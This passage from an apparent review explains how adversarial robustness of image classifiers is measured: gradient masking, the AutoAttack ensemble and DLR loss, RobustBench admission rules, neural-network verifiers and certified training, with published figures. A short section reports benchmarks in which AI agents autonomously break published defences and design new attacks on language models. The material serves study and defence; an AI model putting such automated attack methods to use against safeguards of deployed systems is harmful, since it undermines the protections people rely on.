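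Training with several attack steps does not rule out masking either. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used relative of PGD training, produces networks that mask their gradients for some choices of batch size, learning rate and the weight on its robustness term. The TRADES networks in other studies do not appear to do this. When Antoniou and colleagues attacked one, 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy left 55.47% accuracy and their strongest attack left 53.19%, a smaller gap than on many other models. On a TRADES network trained by Addepalli and colleagues, a gradient-free attack at 12/255 left 40.94% accuracy, while GAMA-PGD, which uses gradients, left 33.32%. A gradient-based attack is expected to be the stronger one when gradients are not masked. The problem seems to depend on particular settings rather than on TRADES as a whole,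 so a TRADES network trained with new settings needs its own check for masking.

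## How does AutoAttack standardise the measurement?

The step size, the loss and the target class can each shift measured robust accuracy, sometimes by several points. Until 2020, a defence's inventors usually chose these settings themselves. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly. They attributed this to the lack of a test that works without retuning for each new defence, so they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and dataset. It is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

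### Auto-PGD

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed to correct three faults in ordinary PGD. PGD uses a fixed step size, moves the same way whether it runs for 20 steps or 1,000, and doesn't check whether the loss is still rising. Auto-PGD starts with steps large enough to cross the whole box of allowed perturbations and shrinks them when progress stalls. The user sets only the total number of steps, N.

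1. Take a gradient step, uₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)) ). The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the box.
2. Add momentum, which carries over part of the previous move: xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (uₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ).
3. Store the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since.
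5. After halving η, return to the stored point and continue from there.

Suppose ε is 8 on the 0–255 scale, and a pixel has just moved from 4 below its original value to 8 below. The gradient now points towards an increase, and a step of 16 would take the pixel to 8 above. The update adds three quarters of that step (+12) and a quarter of the previous move (−1), so the pixel ends up 3 above its original value.

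The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval after that is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first one, Auto-PGD keeps its step size η only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. If the attack halves η at each of the first seven checkpoints, the last few steps have size ε/64.

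The two conditions detect different kinds of loop. A search that bounces between two points raises the loss on every second step, so it fails the 75% test. A longer loop might raise the loss for four steps and lower it on the fifth, which passes the 75% test, but the highest loss does not improve from one round to the next, so the second condition applies.

Croce and Hein tested the scheme by attacking 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. All the attacks used 100 steps and five restarts. The most successful fixed-step version overall used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

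| Loss | Average accuracy under PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Average accuracy under Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

On average, adapting the step size lowers the measured accuracy by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy lowers it by more than four. Auto-PGD's main benefit is that nobody has to find the right step size for each model. PGD did better than Auto-PGD mostly on models where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models mask their gradients, so PGD with such large steps succeeds because it resembles a random search.

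### How large logits hide the gradient

Multiplying all of a network's logits, its raw class scores, by ten does not change which class comes first, but it pushes the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them towards 0 and 1. This can disable an attack that uses cross-entropy, because the gradient of that loss is

∇ₓCE = −(1 − pᵧ) ∇ₓzᵧ + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

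Every term of the gradient contains a probability of error, so all the terms are nearly zero when pᵧ is nearly 1. Small values alone would not hurt PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient, but computers store numbers with limited precision. If a network with two classes has logits of 12 and 0, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.000006, which a computer can easily store. If the logits are ten times larger, the probability is about 10⁻⁵², far below the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format. The computer rounds it to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not change the image.

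Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and others. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, first on the original model and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, without changing any of the model's predictions. Auto-PGD does not solve this problem, because it adapts the step size but still relies on the gradient for a direction. With cross-entropy, it left the model with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, whereas the full AutoAttack left 40.22%. Atzmon and others had reported 43.17%, so their own evaluation had evidently avoided the problem.

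### The DLR loss

The margin loss does not fade in this way, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference between logits. They called the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = (max over j ≠ y of zⱼ − zᵧ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the constant cancels. Adding a constant to all of them has no effect either. The table shows this for an image of a cat, with the logits in the order cat, dog, truck.

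| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |
| 105, 103, 101 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |

DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the model is correct and turns positive once a wrong class has the highest logit. For instance, if the correct class has a logit of 5 and the wrong classes have 6 and 1, DLR is 0.2. The denominator also steers the attack towards a single wrong class. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the wrong classes have 3 and 1, the margin is −2 and DLR is −0.5. Raising the last logit to 2.9 leaves the margin at −2 but lowers DLR to about −0.95. The attack therefore gains more by raising one wrong class's logit while the other stays low than by raising both.

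AutoAttack uses a targeted version, in which the logit of a chosen class t replaces the highest wrong logit:

Targeted DLR = (zₜ − zᵧ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator also has to change. If the target were the third-ranked class, the original denominator would equal the correct class's lead over the target, so the loss would stay at −1 and give the attack a zero gradient. Replacing the third logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth avoids this.

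The margin loss and DLR are about equally good on average across the models compared, but the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than five points better. The case for DLR is that it falls behind by less when it is the weaker of the two.

### The four attacks

The standard version of AutoAttack consists of the following attacks.

| Attack | Information used | Budget per image |
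|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted | Gradients | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Gradients | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Targeted FAB | Gradients | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, but on ImageNet they are nine out of 999. Croce and Hein compared the nine targeted runs with five untargeted runs from random starting points. On datasets other than MNIST, the targeted version of Auto-PGD with DLR reduced accuracy more than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models. On one of those 35, accuracy was 35.93% under the targeted version and 48.41% under the untargeted version.

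FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that gives the image the target label, and succeeds if that change is no larger than ε. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat. If the correct class's score exceeds the target's by m, and g is the gradient of that difference, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches a flat boundary is m / ‖g‖₁. For the linear cat classifier described earlier, which had a score of 0.9 and weights with an L1 norm of 30.72, this is 0.9/30.72, or about 0.029, just inside the bound of 8/255. A deep network's boundary is curved, so FAB repeats the calculation as it moves.

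Rescaling the logits multiplies m and g by the same factor, so the distance does not change. This may be why FAB did well on the model with the vanishing gradients, where it reduced accuracy to 40.73%. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation on ImageNet. The targeted version compares only two classes, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of classes.

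Square Attack is a black-box attack, so it uses only the scores the model returns. It changes a square patch of the image at random and keeps the change if the loss moves toward misclassification. The patches start large and shrink as the search goes on. Because Square Attack needs no gradients, it can find adversarial examples even when a model masks its gradients.

The four attacks run in sequence. Once one of them finds an adversarial example for an image, AutoAttack counts that image as broken and the later attacks skip it. A tutorial by Croce and colleagues shows the procedure on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a shortened version of AutoAttack. The model classified 46 correctly before the attacks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of these, leaving 27. Auto-PGD with DLR then broke one more, so the robust accuracy was 26 out of 50, or 52%.

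### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image, AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining deterministic model, AutoAttack measured 52.84%, slightly above the published 52.81%. The published evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image, compared with 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries in AutoAttack.

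The table gives seven of the CIFAR-10 results, at a bound of 8/255 or 0.031. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
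| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Modified softmax loss | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

Adversarial interpolation had the highest published robustness of the CIFAR-10 defences in the study at 8/255, followed by bilateral adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, both were less robust than the older network of Mądry and colleagues. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would not have revealed this, because both models kept more accuracy under it than their published figures claimed. Switching to the DLR loss lowered their accuracy by more than 30 points. The overestimates therefore changed the ranking of the defences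 as well as their scores, which matters to anyone choosing which ideas to build on.

The table also shows why AutoAttack combines such different attacks. FAB broke no images on the k-winners-take-all model, leaving it at its clean accuracy of 79.28%. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on that model but the weakest on several others. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell behind the best one on the same model. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for Auto-PGD with DLR.

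Combining attacks can lower the measured accuracy even when they are about equally strong. On the model trained with bilateral adversarial training, DLR and FAB each left over 29% accuracy, but AutoAttack, which includes both, left 26.93%.

Square Attack gave the lowest accuracy of any single attack on each of the nine MNIST models, tying with DLR on one. AutoAttack reduced that model's robust accuracy from the published 64.25% to zero.

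Croce and Hein changed the procedure for randomised defences, because the same adversarial image may fool such a model on one run and fail on the next. They averaged accuracy over five runs and averaged 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step. They left out FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where a little noise can undo the error. All nine accuracies were below the published figures, seven by more than 10 points. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was the strongest attack against these defences. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first error, which helps an adversarial image survive the noise.

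Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, without claiming that it was the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

A fixed test ranks models fairly only if it works about equally well on all of them. Croce and colleagues therefore limit which defences may enter the RobustBench leaderboard. A classifier must have generally nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

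The rules therefore exclude the three designs that Athalye and colleagues had linked to gradient masking. Attackers usually have to tailor the known countermeasures to each defence, which makes them hard to standardise, and attacks that need no gradients, such as Square Attack, tend to be weaker. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, since a model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

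These rules exclude some defences that may work. Croce and colleagues accept this bias because they consider a reliable ranking more important than an open one. They intend to relax the rules if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences appear. They also note that randomisation can provide real robustness, sometimes with a mathematical proof.

A leaderboard entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the maintainers test themselves. If the submitters provide only their own AutoAttack result, the maintainers can list it temporarily as unverified.

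AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some models that meet all three rules. The k-winners-take-all model prompted Croce and colleagues to add a warning. Square Attack had lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is a known sign of gradient masking. When they reran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

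AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. This warning would probably appear often on MNIST, which the leaderboard does not cover, given how well Square Attack did there. AutoAttack also warns when a model appears to break one of the admission rules.

Because AutoAttack is well known, researchers may also end up with defences that resist it in particular. RobustBench therefore invites adaptive attacks on its entries, even though these take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. The leaderboard ranks models by best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation, and shows the AutoAttack result next to it.

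AutoAttack can overestimate robustness when it handles part of a defence badly, as it did with MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Adding MeanSparse to one CIFAR-10 network appeared to raise its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. RobustBench reports that an adaptive test, which used Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient for the added operation, reduced this to 68.94%, below the original network's score. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the original network at 42.66% under AutoAttack and the modified one at 44.78%, but the modified network scored only 42.25% under the adaptive test. The correction was smaller for MixedNUTS, a defence that combines several networks, whose CIFAR-10 score fell from 70.08% to 69.71% under an adaptive evaluation.

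### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

Language models that write and run code now do part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents can break published image defences without human help.

Carlini and colleagues' benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 versions that teachers of a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. To collect the first group, they screened more than 600,000 papers and picked 211 with distinct defences and public code. Only 46 of these papers remained, because the code for most would not run even after a few hours of work. For each defence, the agent has to return altered versions of 1,000 images within the usual L-infinity bounds. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy.

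| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Two Anthropic language models, Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4, did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Results on tidy teaching code are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do with the code researchers publish.

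The success rates may overstate or understate the agents' ability. Other researchers had already broken some of the defences, so the language models' training data may describe successful attacks. But no agent could reach 100% if some of the defences are robust. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues from 87.14% to 44.04%, which is slightly more than half the clean accuracy, so it would not count as having broken the network. The criterion is also a poor measure of how tight a bound the agent achieved. An agent that lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 40% succeeds, even if a better attack would reach zero.

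Agents have since designed new attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), their attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any defence. The results on image defences are from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since, so 37% probably understates what current agents could break.

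## How close is measured robust accuracy to the true value?

Attacks give only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network correctly classifies every point in the L-infinity box around an image, can provide a lower bound. This bound is the certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the verifier succeeds.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 images. An attack breaks 300 of them, including those the model misclassified before the attack, and a verifier proves that 450 others are safe. The other 250 are undecided because the attack found nothing and the verifier ran out of time. The robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 45% and 70%. A better attack can lower the top of this range, and a better verifier can raise the bottom. If the attack breaks 20 more images and the verifier proves another 200 safe, the range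 shrinks to between 65% and 68%.

### Attacks newer than AutoAttack

AutoAttack usually gives the upper bound on true robust accuracy. Researchers have since proposed many other attacks for the same ε, and Antoniou and colleagues describe several of them.

- GAMA-PGD adds a term to the margin loss that rewards moving the model's outputs away from those on the unaltered image. The term fades to zero during the run.
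- The MD attack spends the first half of its steps on only one of the two scores in the margin, because the gradient of one can swamp that of the other. The next restart begins with the other score.
- Auto Conjugate Gradient changes the update rule of Auto-PGD so that it draws on gradients from earlier steps. It beat Auto-PGD on a sizeable collection of robust models.
- Adaptive AutoAttack is an ensemble that learns where to start. It picks its starting points using perturbations that have already fooled the model.

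On ordinary adversarially trained models, such attacks find very few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. Addepalli and colleagues ran GAMA-PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 models trained in four ways at 8/255.

| Training method | GAMA-PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 49.03% | 48.58% | 0.45 |
| TRADES | 49.63% | 49.42% | 0.21 |
| AWP, which also perturbs the weights | 50.06% | 49.87% | 0.19 |
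| FAT, which stops the training attack early | 48.41% | 48.14% | 0.27 |

AutoAttack is still stronger than GAMA-PGD on all four, by less than half a point, though GAMA-PGD takes far fewer steps. With several target classes, GAMA came within 0.02 points of AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 discussed earlier. The alternating attack of Antoniou and colleagues beat each of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, but this compares it with individual attacks, not the full ensemble. Doldo and colleagues report that even plain PGD typically comes within one point of AutoAttack on ImageNet. *Adversarial Frontiers*, a 2026 study of a large pool of attacks, found AutoAttack near the best under the L-infinity bound.

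Larger drops, such as those for MeanSparse and k-winners-take-all, come from defences with an unusual component that AutoAttack handles badly. A network defended only by adversarial training has no such component, so there is less reason to expect a large drop.

The agreement between attacks is good evidence that measured robust accuracy is close to the true value, but most of the attacks follow the same gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples. Only a proof can rule out such examples. SoundnessBench, a test set for verifiers, contains networks with deliberately planted adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding.

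### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest proof method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces every number in the network with an interval that is sure to contain all the values the number can take as the image moves around its box. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

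μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Most of these networks then apply a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. IBP applies it to both ends of the interval.

Take an image with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both at 0.5, and let ε be 0.1. The network has two neurons, which compute

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and a₂ = x₁ − x₂

and the correct class leads the only other class by

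lead = 0.25 − ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂)

On the unaltered image, both neurons are at zero, and the lead is 0.25. The image is robust if the lead stays positive everywhere in the box.

Both neurons have a centre of 0 and a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so they range from −0.2 to 0.2, and from 0 to 0.2 after the ReLU. IBP's lower bound on the lead is therefore 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15, which is negative and so doesn't prove that the prediction is robust. The actual lead never falls below 0.05. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only when both pixels are at 0.6, and the second only when x₁ is at 0.6 and x₂ is at 0.4. IBP subtracts both maximums because it bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared inputs.

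### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. The ReLU gets in the way because it has a kink, so the method replaces it with straight lines that lie above and below it. For an input between −0.2 and 0.2, the line 0.5a + 0.1 never lies below the ReLU. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

lead ≥ 0.25 − 0.5(a₁ + a₂) − 0.2 = 0.55 − x₁ ≥ −0.05

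The second pixel cancels out, which IBP does not account for. The bound is better but still negative, because the line is 0.1 too high at the kink.

Branch and bound removes this error by splitting the problem at the kink.

1. If a₁ is negative, the first neuron contributes nothing. The second contributes at most 0.2, so the lead is at least 0.05.
2. If a₁ is positive, its ReLU equals a₁ exactly, but the line for the second neuron still gives a bound of only −0.05. This case needs another split.
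3. If a₁ is positive and a₂ negative, the lead is 0.25 − a₁, which is at least 0.05.
4. If both are positive, the lead is 1.25 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.05.

Every case is now settled, so the image is certified. A verifier is called complete if it continues this way until it finds either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example.

The leading complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, works this way on a graphics processor. The line below a ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the α part of the method tunes these slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound. The β part uses the condition that defines each case, such as a₁ ≥ 0, when calculating the bound. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can instead use mixed-integer programming, which gives each ReLU that might be on or off a variable that is either 0 or 1. The rest of the problem is linear, and a general-purpose solver searches for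 the exact minimum.

Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can change sign within the box, need splitting. With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Good bounds settle most cases early, as in step 1, but in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

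### What verifiers could do in 2026

An annual competition tests verifiers on common hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

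SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries a linear relaxation without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On these problems, a simple attack finds most of the known counterexamples, while most proofs need the more elaborate methods.

The share of solved problems does not carry over to image classifiers in general, because the competition also covers aircraft controllers, power grids and other small networks. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network has 138 million weights and classifies ImageNet pictures, but in some of its 18 problems the attacker can change only one pixel. The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The vision transformers, a newer type of network that is harder to bound, have at most 76,000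 weights and are tested at an ε of only 1/255. The transformer problems include only images that PGD could not break and a simple relaxation could not certify.

A new benchmark in the 2026 competition provides real examples of the range in the hypothetical case. Its seven-layer networks were trained in a way designed to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

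| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At 8/255 the ranges are less than 1.5 points wide. At 2/255 they are so large that the wide network could be more robust than the standard one, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Eliminating this uncertainty would take a lot of computing time. α,β-CROWN used about 35 days of computing time on images it never decided, across these four networks and two for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

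Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one answer from α,β-CROWN that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. A false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample, which is why SoundnessBench plants known errors. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while networks run with rounded numbers, so an image very close to the decision boundary may get a different label on another machine. The organisers' long-term aim is to make verifiers supply proofs that other programs can check.

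### Certified and attacked accuracy on the same network

De Palma trained pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design, one with ordinary adversarial training using ten-step PGD and the other with certified training, which is explained below. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image. Because adversarially trained networks take so long to verify, the certified figures in this table cover only the first 500 test images of CIFAR-10.

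| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Certified | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Certified | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

For the networks with certified training, De Palma also verified the full test set and certified a robust accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255 and 35.52% at 8/255. AutoAttack can therefore have overstated their robust accuracy by at most 6.1 points at 2/255 and 1.3 points at 8/255. The 1.3-point limit is the best evidence here that AutoAttack's estimate is close to the true value at the standard bound.

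For the adversarially trained networks at 8/255, the proofs leave open any true robust accuracy from about zero to 41.62%. The true value is probably near the top of that range, because many different attacks reduce such networks to almost the same accuracy, and because AutoAttack is accurate where proofs can check it. The second reason is an extrapolation from networks with certified training, which changes how a network behaves inside the perturbation box. This makes the network easier to verify, and may also make it easier to attack well.

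### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points that PGD finds, but it does not keep the verifier's intervals narrow, and they can grow quickly. Suppose each neuron takes 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. By the formula for r′, the radius grows tenfold in each layer. A ReLU whose input interval is centred on zero then halves it. After five such layers, the interval is about 3,000 times as wide as in the image. The network's actual outputs may move very little because positive and negative contributions cancel, but the bounds do not account for this, and a large share of the neurons count as unstable.

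Certified accuracy therefore depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Another benchmark in the competition uses a tool called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons. The rewritten network is as robust as the original but harder to verify, so a certified accuracy of zero is not evidence that a network is fragile.

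### What certified training gives up

Certified training puts the bounds into the loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it as the mirror image of adversarial training. PGD underestimates the worst-case loss in the box, since it may miss the worst point, and IBP overestimates it, since it allows for combinations of values that cannot occur:

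loss at the PGD point ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the IBP bounds

Training on the right-hand side keeps the network's intervals narrow. The loosest bounds work best for training. Tighter relaxations estimate the loss more accurately, but their estimates change less smoothly with the weights and so are harder to minimise. The trainer usually starts with ε at zero and raises it gradually, because IBP training is otherwise unstable.

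A network trained only on IBP bounds loses a lot of clean accuracy. Newer methods therefore mix the two sides. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (PGD loss)

and leaves the remaining proofs to branch and bound. In De Palma's experiments α was 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller bound the training is almost entirely adversarial, and a slight pull towards narrow intervals is enough. At the larger bound the IBP loss has to carry half the weight.

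In De Palma's table, certified training lowers clean accuracy by about seven points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255 compared with adversarial training. It also lowers accuracy under AutoAttack, by 2.6 and 4.8 points respectively. In exchange, the certified network at 8/255 comes with proofs of robustness for about 36% of images. De Palma's method already reduces the loss of accuracy a little by training the certified network to imitate the internal signals of an adversarially trained one.

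Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen slowly, from 34.97% with plain IBP training by Shi and others in 2021 to 35.52% with De Palma's method, although clean accuracy has risen from 48.94% to 55.13%. At 2/255, the best figure De Palma lists for plain IBP is 56.18%, compared with 64.60% for De Palma's method and 66.04% for the competition network. Kaulen and colleagues suspected that some reported gains came from better tuning, so they tuned every method with the same automated search and compared the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Most of the older methods improved on their published results, and recent advances turned out smaller than claimed, especially at larger ε. The absolute figures may also be slightly too high, because De Palma, like earlier researchers, tuned the settings on the test images.

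### Other kinds of certificate

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison at 8/255, 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Its architecture avoids the interval problem by making the network 1-Lipschitz, so if no pixel value changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε. If the top score leads by more than 2ε, this proves that no such change can alter the prediction. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies only 56.94%, well below the best ordinary networks. Its result at 8/255 is also far below the 71.07% that the strongest network mentioned so far achieves under AutoAttack.

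Such a proof works only if the Lipschitz limit holds everywhere. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) encourages a limit by adding random noise to training images and penalising the network whenever its output changes too much. The paper notes that this checks only the sampled points, so the robustness it reports is empirical, not certified.

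Randomised smoothing can certify large networks, because it needs only their answers. It adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If this class wins with a probability of at least p, the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses this method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. A winning probability of 84% then certifies a radius of about 0.25. The certificate applies to the vote and not to the network's answer on a single image, and it carries a small chance of error, here 0.1%, because p is estimated from samples.

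The method mainly certifies robustness in the L2 norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74, since the distance grows with the square root of the number of values. A radius of 0.25 therefore covers an L-infinity change of only about 1.2/255. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies received the same label, the certified radius would be about 0.8, less than half of the 1.74 needed to cover the standard L-infinity bound of 8/255. More noise would extend the radius but make the images harder to classify.

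## How robust are today's adversarially trained models, and what does robustness cost?

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. When Bunzel reviewed the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026, the top model kept 75.28%. Most of the improvement comes from larger networks and far more training images. Adversarially trained models still make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do, and researchers disagree about whether they always will.

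### The current records

| Dataset | ε | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack before MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 59.56% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network, and the two numbers in its name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic design. Swin-L is a large vision transformer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images. The CIFAR-100 network was also trained on synthetic images. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 leaderboard models use no extra training data. All three records and the newest model on the leaderboard date from 2024.

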